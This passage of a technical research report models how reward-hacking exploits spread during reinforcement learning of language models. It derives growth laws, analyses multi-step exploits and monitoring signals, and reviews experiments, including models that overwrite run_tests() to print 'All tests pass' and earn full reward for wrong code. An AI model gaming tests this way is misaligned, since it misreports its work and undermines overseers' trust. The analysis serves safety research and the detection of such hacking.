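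Each law gives a smooth curve without a threshold, and the growth rate rises steadily until x reaches one half, so the bend in the curve doesn't mark a change in the exploit. Even exponential growth looks like a long pause followed by a jump if it starts low enough. The effect is stronger under the softmax laws because the exploit's doubling time gets shorter as it spreads.

The same goes for a signal that Prime Intellect reports in all its hacking runs. The variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two training steps of the takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained "silver". The variance of any yes-or-no reward is x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is one half. A peak near the middle of the rise would therefore appear under all three laws. It would also appear at the end of a valley crossing, because by then the complete exploit is spreading like any other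 rewarded behaviour.

### Small groups

The GRPO law assumes groups large enough to represent the model's behaviour. Real groups hold perhaps 4 to 16 rollouts, so most contain no example of a rare exploit. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact strength of GRPO's average update for any group size G. If S rollouts in a group succeed, the group's contribution is proportional to √(S(G − S)).

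A lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), however rare the exploit is. Normalisation can't compensate for rarity beyond that. Once x is well below 1/G, nearly every group that contains the exploit contains it once, and the average growth rate becomes

dx/dt ≈ η·√(G − 1)·x²

which is the plain-gradient law again with a larger constant. For G = 16, the exploit grows at about 85% of the rate in the GRPO law when x is 10%, but at only an eighth of it when x is 0.1%. Lowering x0 from 1% to 0.01% then lengthens the wait about 80 times instead of 10. The correction matters most for the exploits that start rarest, which are also the ones whose late onset most invites a special explanation.

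Wang, Li and colleagues average only over groups with mixed results, which gives a third answer. Groups without the exploit no longer dilute the update, so one factor of x cancels and growth is proportional to x, as in the replicator law. Some trainers work this way, such as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal. But the replicator law then holds only if the exploit is the sole source of mixed groups and time is measured in updates. At x = 0.1%, the model has to generate about 63 groups of 16 to get one that contains the exploit, so growth per rollout is no faster than before.

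The optimiser can have a similar effect. AdamW, which Wang, Li and colleagues used, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. This partly offsets the slowdown caused by an exploit's rarity if the exploit provides the only gradient that a parameter receives, but not if honest learning already produces large gradients in the same parameter.

Theorists also disagree about the exponent because they make different assumptions. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) writes GRPO as a replicator equation with an extra multiplier of at most √(G − 1). Under this equation, a rare exploit grows exponentially from the start. The equation applies advantages directly to probabilities, whereas Rad and colleagues pass them through the softmax twice. Neither description matches a neural network exactly, since one parameter affects the probabilities of many outputs.

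Rad and colleagues' experiments test which way training moves, not how quickly, so they don't settle the matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped some of the rewards at random. With clean rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8%. When wrong answers passed slightly more often than right ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%. This supports their prediction that a behaviour becomes more common if its reward is above average and less common if it is below. The experiments don't test growth from a starting rate far below 1%.

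### When honest answers also earn reward

All three laws assume that the exploit is the only way to earn reward, but a model that is learning to program also solves some problems. Suppose that rollouts without the exploit pass at a rate h. The noisy-reward version of Rad and colleagues' equation covers this case if one counts those passes as false positives. The standard deviation of the group's rewards now stays near √(h(1 − h)) no matter how rare the exploit is. GRPO's boost for rare successes disappears, and the exploit grows at about

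η·√((1 − h)/h)·x²

even in very large groups. The 3/2 power therefore applies only on prompts where honest success is rarer than the exploit itself, which is one reason why task difficulty matters so much.

That calculation lumps all other rollouts together, as if training could not tell a correct solution from a failed one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate the two. They track the hacked share q, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, under plain gradient training with a checker that accepts every correct answer. The share grows if and only if

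(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0

where s_H, s_G and s_N are the average directions in parameter space that make exploits, correct answers and rejected answers more probable. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so hacking tends to feed on itself. The first term measures a side effect of honest learning. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers.

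In the simplest case, exploits, correct answers and rejected answers have one logit each, so the formula's first term equals −1 and its second equals 2q. The hacked share then grows only if it already exceeds one half. A rare exploit that earns no more reward than a correct answer would lose share to it, because training reinforces each in proportion to how often the model produces it. Variety among the correct answers lowers this threshold. If they come in ten equally common forms and the exploit in only one, the exploit gains share once it is more common than any single correct form, which happens above q = 1/11.

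Rare exploits do take over in real runs, so something must get them past this barrier. On prompts the model cannot solve, the exploit has no correct answers to compete with, and what the model learns there carries over to other prompts through the shared parameters. The side effect may also favour the exploit where honest solutions exist. Moya and colleagues show that its sign can be positive or negative and can change during training. This makes any one-variable growth law less reliable as a forecast for a coding run, since two exploits with the same x0 and the same reward may grow at different speeds, or one may grow while the other shrinks.

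### Momentum as another cause of a slow start

Training curves can also start flat for reasons unconnected with rarity. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model the average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring in thick oil. Momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each update over into the next, acts as the weight. So does lag, which arises when the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. In the critically damped case, where the reward approaches its final level as fast as it can without overshooting, the fraction of the total rise completed by time t is

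1 − (1 + ωt)·e^(−ωt)

with a single constant ω for the speed. The curve starts flat, is steepest at t = 1/ω and then levels off. Ghosh and colleagues fitted it to the training rewards of three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It accounted for at least 91% of the variance in every case.

That is a good fit, but the flat part is short. The oscillator model completes 1% of its rise in 9% of the time it takes to complete half. By contrast, an exploit that starts at 0.1% under the GRPO law stays below 1% for 69% of the time it takes to reach 50%. Momentum and lag could therefore slow the first few updates of a run, but they are unlikely to explain a latent period that fills most of it. The oscillator's timing also doesn't depend on the starting rate. Ghosh and colleagues derive the equation by approximating the dynamics close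 to the final plateau, so it describes how a behaviour settles but provides little information about how a rare one starts to grow.

The same limitation probably explains an apparent conflict over group size. Ghosh and colleagues find that groups of 4 and 16 give nearly the same average reward curve, but the formula for small groups implies that a rare exploit grows √(15/3) ≈ 2.2 times as fast per update with 16 rollouts per prompt as with 4. Successes are common in the plateau region, so groups of either size usually contain a mixture of results there, whereas an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts is absent from most groups of either size.

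### A test with planted keywords

The best available check on the growth laws is a set of small Prime Intellect runs, each of which rewarded one hidden keyword. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to write a story about an ancient forest, and none of the formatting rules from the "silver" runs applied. The keywords ranged from "whisper", which already appeared in 84% of the stories, to "Tuesday", which has no natural place in them. Each run lasted 100 training steps with 128 rollouts per step.

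The last three columns below give the predicted number of training steps needed to reach one half. The constant in each law comes from the "midnight" run, so the predictions in that row match the data by construction.

| Word | Starting rate | Observed | Replicator | GRPO | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
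| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 58 | 165 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100, so it would probably have passed 50% almost immediately. The GRPO law's predictions are within a factor of two on every row. The replicator law is nearly exact for "forgotten" but predicts less than a third of the wait for "Tuesday". The plain-gradient law predicts far too fast a spread for the common word and too slow a spread for the rare ones.

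Prime Intellect summarises the wait as log-linear above a starting rate of about 1%, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five steps, and says the relationship flattens below 1%. The log-linear claim rests on only two words, because "whisper" had passed one half before training began. The flattening is hard to reconcile with the table. Each halving of the starting rate adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". The number of steps added grows as words get rarer, which is expected if growth is close to exponential at moderate rates and closer to x² at very low ones.

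The starting rates are much less certain than their two decimal places suggest. All of them are whole multiples of 1/640, as they would be if Prime Intellect had counted each word in 640 sample stories. "Tuesday" would then have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The GRPO law fits the "Tuesday" run if the true rate was 0.05%, and the plain-gradient law fits it if the rate was 0.26%, so this run can't distinguish between them. It is evidence against the replicator law, which would need a rate below one in ten billion.

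Sampling also limits what the "Tuesday" run can show. A word with a rate of 0.16% appears about once in five batches of 128, so most early updates contain no information about it. By chance alone, about one run in seven would not produce the word in its first ten batches. The growth laws describe an average over many runs, but Prime Intellect appears to have run each word only once.

A single constant for all the words is questionable too, because some words are easier to work into a forest story than others. "Copper" fitted in as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" moved the model from fairy tales towards adventure stories, and nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20. An update that has to change so much of the text may well raise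 the keyword's probability more slowly, and the model would then learn "Tuesday" late for a reason that has little to do with the word's starting rate.

It is also unclear which law the runs should have followed. According to Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, the default advantage in its training software is the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the keyword runs used this default, they should in theory have followed the plain-gradient law, and the better fit of the GRPO law would be partly luck. A later version of Prime Intellect's documentation keeps the default but describes a filter that removes rollouts with zero advantage before the trainer averages over the rest. Such a filter pushes growth towards the replicator law as long as nearly every batch contains the word, which with 128 rollouts requires a rate above roughly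 1%. This would match the change in the table, but the runs may not have used the filter.

A test of valley crossing depends as much on an accurate x0 as on the choice of law. An estimate of x0 from one or two sightings can easily be off by a factor of three, which changes the predicted wait by a factor of 1.7 under the GRPO law and about 3 under the plain-gradient law. A valley that only doubled the wait would therefore be hard to distinguish from an error in x0.

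## Exploits whose incomplete versions cost nothing

On a fitness plateau, only the complete exploit earns more reward than honest work, and the difference is s = 1 − h. The growth laws for one-step exploits cover this case with a small change.

### How the joint probability grows

Suppose an exploit needs k steps and each step's probability p_i has its own logit z_i. The steps needn't be independent, because p_2 can stand for the probability of the second step given the first. The probability of completing all k steps is the product x = p_1·p_2·…·p_k, and the average reward is h + s·x.

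Plain gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. A small rise in z_i changes p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and x is proportional to p_i, so

dz_i/dt = s·x(1 − p_i)

dp_i/dt = s·x·p_i(1 − p_i)²

The relative growth of a product is the sum of the relative growth of its factors, which gives

dx/dt = s·x²·Σ(1 − p_i)²

For k = 1, this reduces to the plain-gradient law. While every step is rare, each term in the sum is close to 1, so dx/dt is about k·s·x² and the wait is about 1/(k·s·x0). The factor k appears because a complete exploit contains all k steps, so each reward raises k probabilities at once. Requiring a step that already occurs in 90% of rollouts makes almost no difference, because the step adds only 0.01 to the sum and hardly lowers x0.

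GRPO's normalisation changes the power of x but not the sum, because the standard deviation depends on how often rollouts earn reward, not on how many steps that takes. The assumption of separate logits matters more. If all k steps depended on one shared logit, the factor would be k² instead of k. Under the replicator law, which acts on whole rollouts, the number of steps would drop out.

The table compares three exploits that all start at 0.01%, under the plain-gradient law.

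| Exploit | Time to reach one half | Share of that time spent below 1% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.01% | 10,017/s | 98.9% | 27/s |
| Two steps at 1% each | 5,215/s | 98.5% | 38/s |
| Four steps at 10% each | 3,373/s | 97.6% | 64/s |

The two-step exploit takes about half as long as the one-step exploit. The four-step exploit takes a third as long instead of a quarter, because steps at 10% are no longer very rare. The three curves have similar shapes.

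The rise from 10% to 90% is slower when there are more steps, because near the end the remaining failures are spread over k steps and the sum shrinks to about (1 − x)²/k. The rise lasts 0.3% as long as the wait with one step and 1.9% as long with four. For the same x0, a more abrupt rise is therefore slight evidence of fewer steps, not of epistasis.

Extra steps lengthen the latent period only by making x0 smaller. A third step at 1% lowers x0 to one in a million and raises the wait to about 344,000/s, 66 times as long as with two. In the running example from population genetics, one more neutral mutation with a rate of 1 in 10,000 multiplied the wait by less than six, whereas one more exploit step with that probability would multiply the wait in training by several thousand. This is because a partial exploit leaves no descendants in which the missing step could occur later.

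### How flat the plateau has to be

Real plateaus are rarely level. Under the either-or rule of the overwrite runs, step A pays a little by itself if its tests let through a fraction w of wrong solutions. With p and q as the probabilities of steps A and B, the pull on step A's logit becomes

(1 − h)·p(1 − p)·[w(1 − q) + q]

The term with w comes from partial exploits and the last q from complete ones, so partial exploits contribute more once w exceeds roughly q. If only 1% of rollouts with step A also contain step B, tests that wrongly accept 1% of bad code are enough to double the pull on step A.

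With w = 10% and both steps starting at 1%, step A would reach 50% after about 1,000/(1 − h), compared with a wait of 5,215/(1 − h) for the complete exploit on a level plateau. Once step A is common, only a one-step exploit remains, which starts at 1% and needs little further time. A plateau with such a slight slope would look level in any ordinary reward plot. A late onset could therefore reflect a truly level plateau only if the partial exploit's payoff is smaller than the chance of completing it, a condition that is hard to meet when the second step is rare.

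### What an early warning could detect

For two steps that start at 1% each, the model gives the following course on a level plateau.

| Share of the wait elapsed | Probability of each step | Probability of the complete exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 13% | 1.7% |

When 90% of the latent period has passed, each step is only about three times as frequent as at the start, and the complete exploit about ten times. An alarm set at 2% of rollouts would go off with less than 1% of the period left.

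Counting the separate steps gives earlier notice than counting complete exploits. Suppose each update uses 1,024 rollouts, and someone compares ten updates at the start with ten at the halfway point. Complete exploits go from about one to about two, which could easily be chance. Appearances of step A go from about 102 to 146, a rise of more than four standard deviations. Step A becomes more common even though it still earns nothing by itself, because the reward for complete exploits reinforces it. But the rise may also have an innocent cause, since a model that is learning to write better programs might well write more genuine tests.

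The growth law also gives a rough forecast of when an exploit will take over. Under the plain-gradient law, 1/x falls linearly, so an exploit that has taken 50 updates to double has about 50 left before it takes over. Under the GRPO law for large groups, 1/√x falls linearly, and the same exploit has about 120 updates left. Neither forecast depends on k, the number of steps in the exploit, so both can be used when k is unknown. For the same reason, k can't be inferred from the curve of complete exploits.

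A monitor could look inside the model instead of at its output. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied small transformers learning algorithmic tasks from correct answers. Their performance stayed flat for a long time, then suddenly rose to near the optimum. The paper tracked the attention map (which inputs the model draws on), repetition in the output and similarity between internal states, and found that attention learning was central to leaving the plateau. Those models learned by supervision, where every example carries a signal. An internal measure would have less to detect in reward training that has not yet produced a complete exploit.

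### Waiting for the first complete exploit

The equations treat x as a smooth average, but an exploit can't affect an update unless it appears in a rollout. If each update uses 1,024 rollouts and each step has a 1% chance of occurring, every additional step makes the average wait for the first complete exploit a hundred times longer.

| Steps at 1% each | Probability per rollout | Updates until the first complete exploit |
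|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 100,000 |

A run of 1,000 updates would have a 1% chance of producing the four-step exploit, and runs that did produce it would do so at an unpredictable time.

If only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, it has an advantage of √15, but if all 16 fail, the prompt adds nothing to the update. Ding (2026) calls such prompts cliffs in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*. Ding fitted a small temporary adapter to the reference solutions for these prompts and sampled again with the adapter switched on. About 43% of the all-failure groups then had a usable signal.

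The onset is more regular when each success changes the model less. If each complete exploit multiplies x by 1.1, the next one arrives a little sooner on average, and the waits add up to about 11 times the first wait. For two steps at 1%, the latent period is then about 110 updates and varies by about 22% between runs. If each success doubles x, the latent period is twice the first wait, or about 20 updates, and varies by 58%. As the effect of one success grows, the timing approaches the exponential distribution of a population waiting for its first successful mutant. A wide spread of onset times across random seeds is therefore compatible with a plateau, but a one-step exploit with the same x0 could produce the same spread.

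### Exponentially small gradients in long chains

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) has a well-known result about rewards that lie at the end of a chain of actions. The paper considers a row of H + 2 states with four possible actions in each, where only the last state offers a reward. If the probability of the right action is below 1/4 in every state, the policy is far from optimal, yet the gradient of the expected reward is at most (1/3)^(H/4). Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to leave flat regions don't help.

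The theorem concerns exact gradients, so the surface itself is that flat, and more rollouts would only measure the flatness more accurately. With realistic sampling, the estimated gradient would nearly always be exactly zero.

Exploits with two to four steps are far too short for the theorem, whose condition on H covers the gradient itself only for chains of about 560 actions or more, where the bound is around 10⁻⁶⁷. For short chains, the formula s·x(1 − p_i) gives the size of the gradient directly, and the gradient is small for the same reason, because it is multiplied by a product of small probabilities. The theorem uses the probabilities themselves as parameters, whereas language models use a softmax. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that the softmax version has its own exponentially slow cases.

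*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also stresses that this weakness of policy gradients does not extend to all learning algorithms. Algorithms that seek out rarely visited states solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

A result closer to language models shows that the number of attempts needed depends on x0 itself. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model that writes a response token by token and earns a reward only if the whole response is correct. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of rewarded attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/α. With a suitable learning rate, the length of the response has almost no further effect. If the base model does no better than guessing, however, α shrinks exponentially with length, so the number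 of attempts needed grows exponentially. A reward that checks each token as the model writes it removes this exponential growth, just as a payoff for partial exploits removes the plateau.

### Long plateaus in the learning of real skills

Language models show the same flat-then-steep curves when they learn legitimate multi-step tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria. To solve a puzzle, the model writes a small program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs did not improve the model.

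For about 100 updates, Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test passed, before returning to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about another 450 updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They describe the jump as the model discovering the key strategy, but slow amplification of a strategy it already had would look the same. They used 768 rollouts per update, so even a 0.01% success rate would have produced about 35 correct programs during those 450 updates, and training could have reinforced each one.

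The role of partial credit is more informative than the curve. Incomplete solutions briefly earned reward, and after that the model could learn from a reward from which it had previously learned nothing. The method did not work on a harder puzzle family, which stayed at zero throughout. Saving successful rollouts and reusing them when the same puzzle came up again made the jump happen earlier. With a faulty checker, this reuse would also speed up exploits, because they would be saved as successes.

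Theoretical models of such learning give nearly the same equation as the k-step derivation. In Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a small transformer must apply L operations in the right order and is rewarded for the right final result. The gradient is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), where Δ measures how much more probable the correct operation is than an irrelevant one. In the k-step derivation, the gradient on each logit is s·p^k(1 − p) when the exploit steps are equally likely. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, obtained a similar power for a one-layer network that must get T decisions in a row right. The more decisions it needed, the longer the plateau before the jump. Rewarding a smaller number of correct decisions shortened the plateau but lowered the network's final accuracy.

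Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply two numbers of equal length. Accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates when the model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but was still zero after 1,000 updates when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training data mixed lengths from three to nine digits, the model learned the longer ones in turn, with accuracy on each length starting to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, the gaps between lengths were too wide. Accuracy on six-digit numbers rose only after a long plateau, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

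Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a sharper version for a simple transformer that follows a chain of links to its end. If the training data contain enough short chains, training time grows polynomially with chain length. Without them, the model's behaviour barely changes for an exponentially long time. The effect was weaker when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations. Training only on the hardest problems still reached 52.9% accuracy on those problems, compared with 96.2% for a mixture of all difficulties and 91.6% for a mixture without the hardest third.

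For exploits, the easy examples would be prompts on which fewer steps suffice. Suppose that most harnesses in a training set can be exploited only if the model both edits the test file and inserts an exit call, while a few can be exploited with the exit call alone. Training on those few can make the exit call common, and because the model uses the same parameters on every prompt, the exit call becomes more common on the others too. If its probability on those other prompts rises from 1% to 50% while that of the file edit stays at 1%, the remaining wait for the two-step exploit falls from about 5,200/s to about 180/s. An estimate based on the two-step exploit's rate in the untrained model would then put its onset far too late.

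## Exploits whose incomplete versions lose reward

A valley is possible when the model's own run_tests() completely replaces the real tests. A rollout that contains step A, which we call an attempt, earns 1 if step B follows and 0 if it doesn't. A rollout without step A earns h on average, so a failed attempt earns h less than that average, which is the deepest valley a pass-or-fail reward allows.

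### Why attempts decline and then return

The average reward is

J = p·q + (1 − p)·h

An attempt earns q on average and any other rollout earns h, so training makes attempts more common only when q exceeds h. No such condition applies to step B. Within an attempt, the only alternative to step B is a failure worth nothing, so training raises q whenever the model samples attempts, however large h is. If each choice has its own logit, plain gradient training gives

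dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²·(q − h)

dq/dt = p·q²(1 − q)²

with time in units of one over the learning rate.

Even a failed attempt raises q slightly, because making a failure less probable makes its alternative more probable. But nearly all the progress comes from successes. With q at 5% and h at 20%, GRPO raises step B's logit about 76 times as much after a success as after a failure.

If q starts below h, attempts become rarer while the few that remain succeed more and more often. Once q passes h, attempts start to pay and p rises again. While p and q are small, dividing the first equation by the second gives d(ln p)/dq = 1/q − h/q². Integrating this up to q = h gives the lowest value that p reaches:

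p_min = p0·(h/q0)·exp(1 − h/q0)

The depth of the dip depends exponentially on the ratio of h to q0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies both equations by the same factor, so in large groups it changes the dip's duration but not its depth.

Li and colleagues prove that a similar dip occurs in longer chains of choices, even with exact gradients. In their construction, the probability of the best action in one state keeps falling until training has nearly perfected the action two states further along. Ignoring constants, the training time for each state is at least the training time for the state two further along, raised to the power 1.5, so the delays compound. An exploit with two steps has only one such delay, but a valley with several intermediate steps that lose reward could have a series of them.

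### Two worked cases

The table uses p0 = q0 = 5%. The formula assumes that p and q stay small, but q does not when h is 0.4, so the table also gives the result of integrating the full equations numerically.

| | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest p by the formula | 1.0% | 0.036% |
| Attempts per 1,024 rollouts at that point | 10 | 0.4 |
| Lowest p by the full equations | 0.81% | 0.012% |
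| Attempts per 1,024 rollouts at that point | 8 | 0.12 |
| Time until half of all rollouts contain the complete exploit | 2,050 | 95,000 |
| The same on a level plateau | 310 | 420 |

If one update advances the equations by three units of time, crossing the plateau takes 100 to 140 updates. Crossing the shallower valley takes about 680 updates, and crossing the deeper one takes about 32,000, far more than the few hundred in a typical experiment. Doubling the honest solve rate therefore turns a delay into a nearly permanent barrier.

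The full course for h = 0.2 is as follows.

| Time | Attempts (p) | Share of attempts that succeed (q) | Complete exploits (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6% | 0.18% |
| 530 | 1.2% | 10% | 0.12% |
| 1,260 | 0.8% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 1,600 | 0.9% | 30% | 0.28% |
| 1,900 | 1.8% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 2,020 | 7.0% | 70% | 4.9% |
| 2,050 | about 50% | 86% | over 40% |

Complete exploits become rarer at first, even though each earns the full reward, because they share step A with the failed attempts and training suppresses step A. They start to become more common when q reaches about half of h.

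On a plateau, a rise in the frequency of step A is an early warning of the exploit. When incomplete versions lose reward, step A stays below its starting frequency for about 98% of the wait for the exploit, so someone who counted attempts would conclude that training was removing the problem. The success rate among attempts does give warning, because it rises from the start.

### How sampling can stall the crossing

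At the bottom of the deeper valley, the 1,024 rollouts in an update include an attempt about one time in eight and a complete exploit about one time in twenty. In the other updates q can't rise. Because q's rate of change is proportional to p, raising q from 5% to 40% takes a fixed number of attempts at a given learning rate and batch size. The model takes longer to make that many attempts as they become rarer.

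Chance can also make the dip deeper than the equations for average behaviour predict. Most early attempts fail, and each failure lowers p while hardly changing q. If the learning rate is high and no early attempt succeeds, a few updates may make attempts so rare that none occur in the rest of the run.

Theory supports the distinction between exact and sampled training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that when there is a single choice to make and the softmax gradients are exact, the best action's probability eventually rises from any starting point. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that sampling can remove this guarantee. If each update divides the sampled reward by the sampled action's probability, training has a nonzero chance of sampling only worse actions forever. GRPO's updates are less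 extreme, so the result shows that permanent loss can happen in policy optimisation, but not how often it happens to a language model.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update changes the model without containing a given rare success. If a fraction μ of rollouts earn reward and a fraction τ belong to the rare kind, the probability for a group of N is

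(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

This is true of 95% of groups of 16 at the bottom of the shallower valley and 99.9% at the bottom of the deeper one. Nearly every group there trains the model on honest successes and failures and provides no evidence that the exploit works.

In the two-logit model, such a group doesn't change p, because its advantages sum to zero. A real model shares parameters between behaviours, so p may drift. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct, and found that training could reduce the probability of correct answers it hadn't sampled even while total accuracy rose. The loss was greatest with medium-sized groups, since small groups often produced no update and very large ones included the rare answers. Similarly, on a set of competition mathematics problems, training language models with groups of 8 instead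 of 2 improved accuracy on one attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The algorithm treats an exploit that passes the checker as a correct answer, so training could presumably reduce the probability of a rare exploit in the same way.

### A recorded dip and rebound

The published runs that look most like a valley crossing are in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could overwrite run_tests(), though no prompt encouraged them to. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. Each training step used GRPO on 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts.

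Both models went through the same three phases:

- In steps 0 to 10, a large fraction of rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of them failed. The models wrote assertions that their own solutions could not pass.
- In steps 10 to 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- From about step 25, rewriting returned and took over. The new test functions made no assertions and simply printed a message of success.

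The early failures were often errors in the tests. In one example from step 5, Phi-4-mini's task was to decide whether two strings were exactly one edit apart. It wrote a test whose expected answer for "abc" and "abdc" was "no", although the two differ by a single inserted letter. The rollout earned only the 0.5 for compiling. By step 100 the model was writing a run_tests() that printed "All tests pass", and it received the full 3.5 for wrong code.

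The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models. Wu and Tang argue that the models retreat from rewriting because it fails, then rebound because they solve too few problems to earn enough reward honestly. Two further experiments support this. In the first, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. In the second, they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made the takeover happen earlier in both models.

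In the attempt-and-success model, attempts declined because the assertions failed so often that q was below h. Among the remaining attempts, only those with a print-only body passed, so q rose until rewriting earned more reward than honest work.

With suitable starting values, the equations reproduce the timing quite well. Suppose half of all rollouts begin as attempts, 2% of attempts succeed, and h is 10%. (After training without write access, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the LeetCode test problems and Llama 6.8%.) The share of attempts falls below 20% at time 95, reaches a low of 15%, climbs back above 20% at about 225 and passes 50% at about 250. If each update advances the equations by ten units, the retreat begins around step 10 and the takeover around step 25.

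However, these values were chosen to fit, and the result is very sensitive to them. If 5% of attempts succeed at the start, the attempt rate only falls to 45%, which is barely a retreat. If 1% succeed, it falls to 0.25%, or less than one attempt per update, and a quick rebound becomes very unlikely. Seeds of the same model share starting rates, so their agreement is unsurprising. It is harder to explain with the valley account why two different models both landed in the narrow range between these outcomes.

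The same sensitivity could explain what happened on the easier problems. Raising h from 10% to 20% in the example lowers the minimum from 15% of rollouts to 0.18%. A model that solves more of the easier problems could therefore lose the exploit for the rest of the run, while a weaker model recovers it.

The cap is also consistent with a fitness valley. With h = 0.4, about 102 of 256 rollouts are correct, and a cap of 50 discards roughly half of them. If the discarded rollouts still count towards the group average, training starts to favour attempts when q reaches 28% instead of 40%. If they don't count, the threshold is 25%. In both cases training crosses the valley sooner. But a one-step exploit would also spread faster if fewer correct answers competed with it, so the cap doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

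Scarcity of reward explains why the models don't keep working honestly, but not why they return to the exploit with a different kind of test function. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly refined the models' understanding of what passes, but neither experiment tests this. Selection among exploit attempts explains the change directly, provided that enough attempts continue during the retreat. At the worked example's attempt rate of 15%, each update contains 38 attempts, which is enough. At 1%, the whole 15-step retreat would contain about 38 attempts, and with q at 5% only about two would succeed. Two successes would give training little to reinforce, so the rise in q would need another explanation. For instance, honest practice might have made print statements more common generally.

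Another, simpler possibility is that print-only functions were a separate, rare behaviour from the start, and that training amplified them while the assertions died out for unrelated reasons. The complete exploit would then have become more common from the first update, whereas in a valley it first becomes rarer. Counting print-only functions during the first 25 steps would help to distinguish the two explanations.

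### Scarce honest reward without a valley

Task difficulty affects one-step exploits too, so its influence on the rebound isn't specific to valleys. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the visible task but kept the hidden bonus for "silver" the same. The model had to write a short text that followed a list of formatting rules, and the runs differed in how the rules counted towards the score.

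| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

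The exploit spread fastest when the task was unreachable, somewhat more slowly when the model had already mastered it, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect calls this competing gradients. Each update carries limited information, and a visible task that the model can still improve at uses up much of it. Forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also sped up the exploit's spread, apparently because it capped the visible reward. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so the smaller differences, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be noise.

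The result for mastered tasks would not carry over to a harness that can be passed either honestly or by cheating. Prime Intellect's bonus is added to the visible reward, so a model with a perfect visible score still gains by adding "silver". A model that already solves every problem gains nothing by overwriting the test function, and a failed attempt would lose reward, so mastery should suppress a valley exploit.

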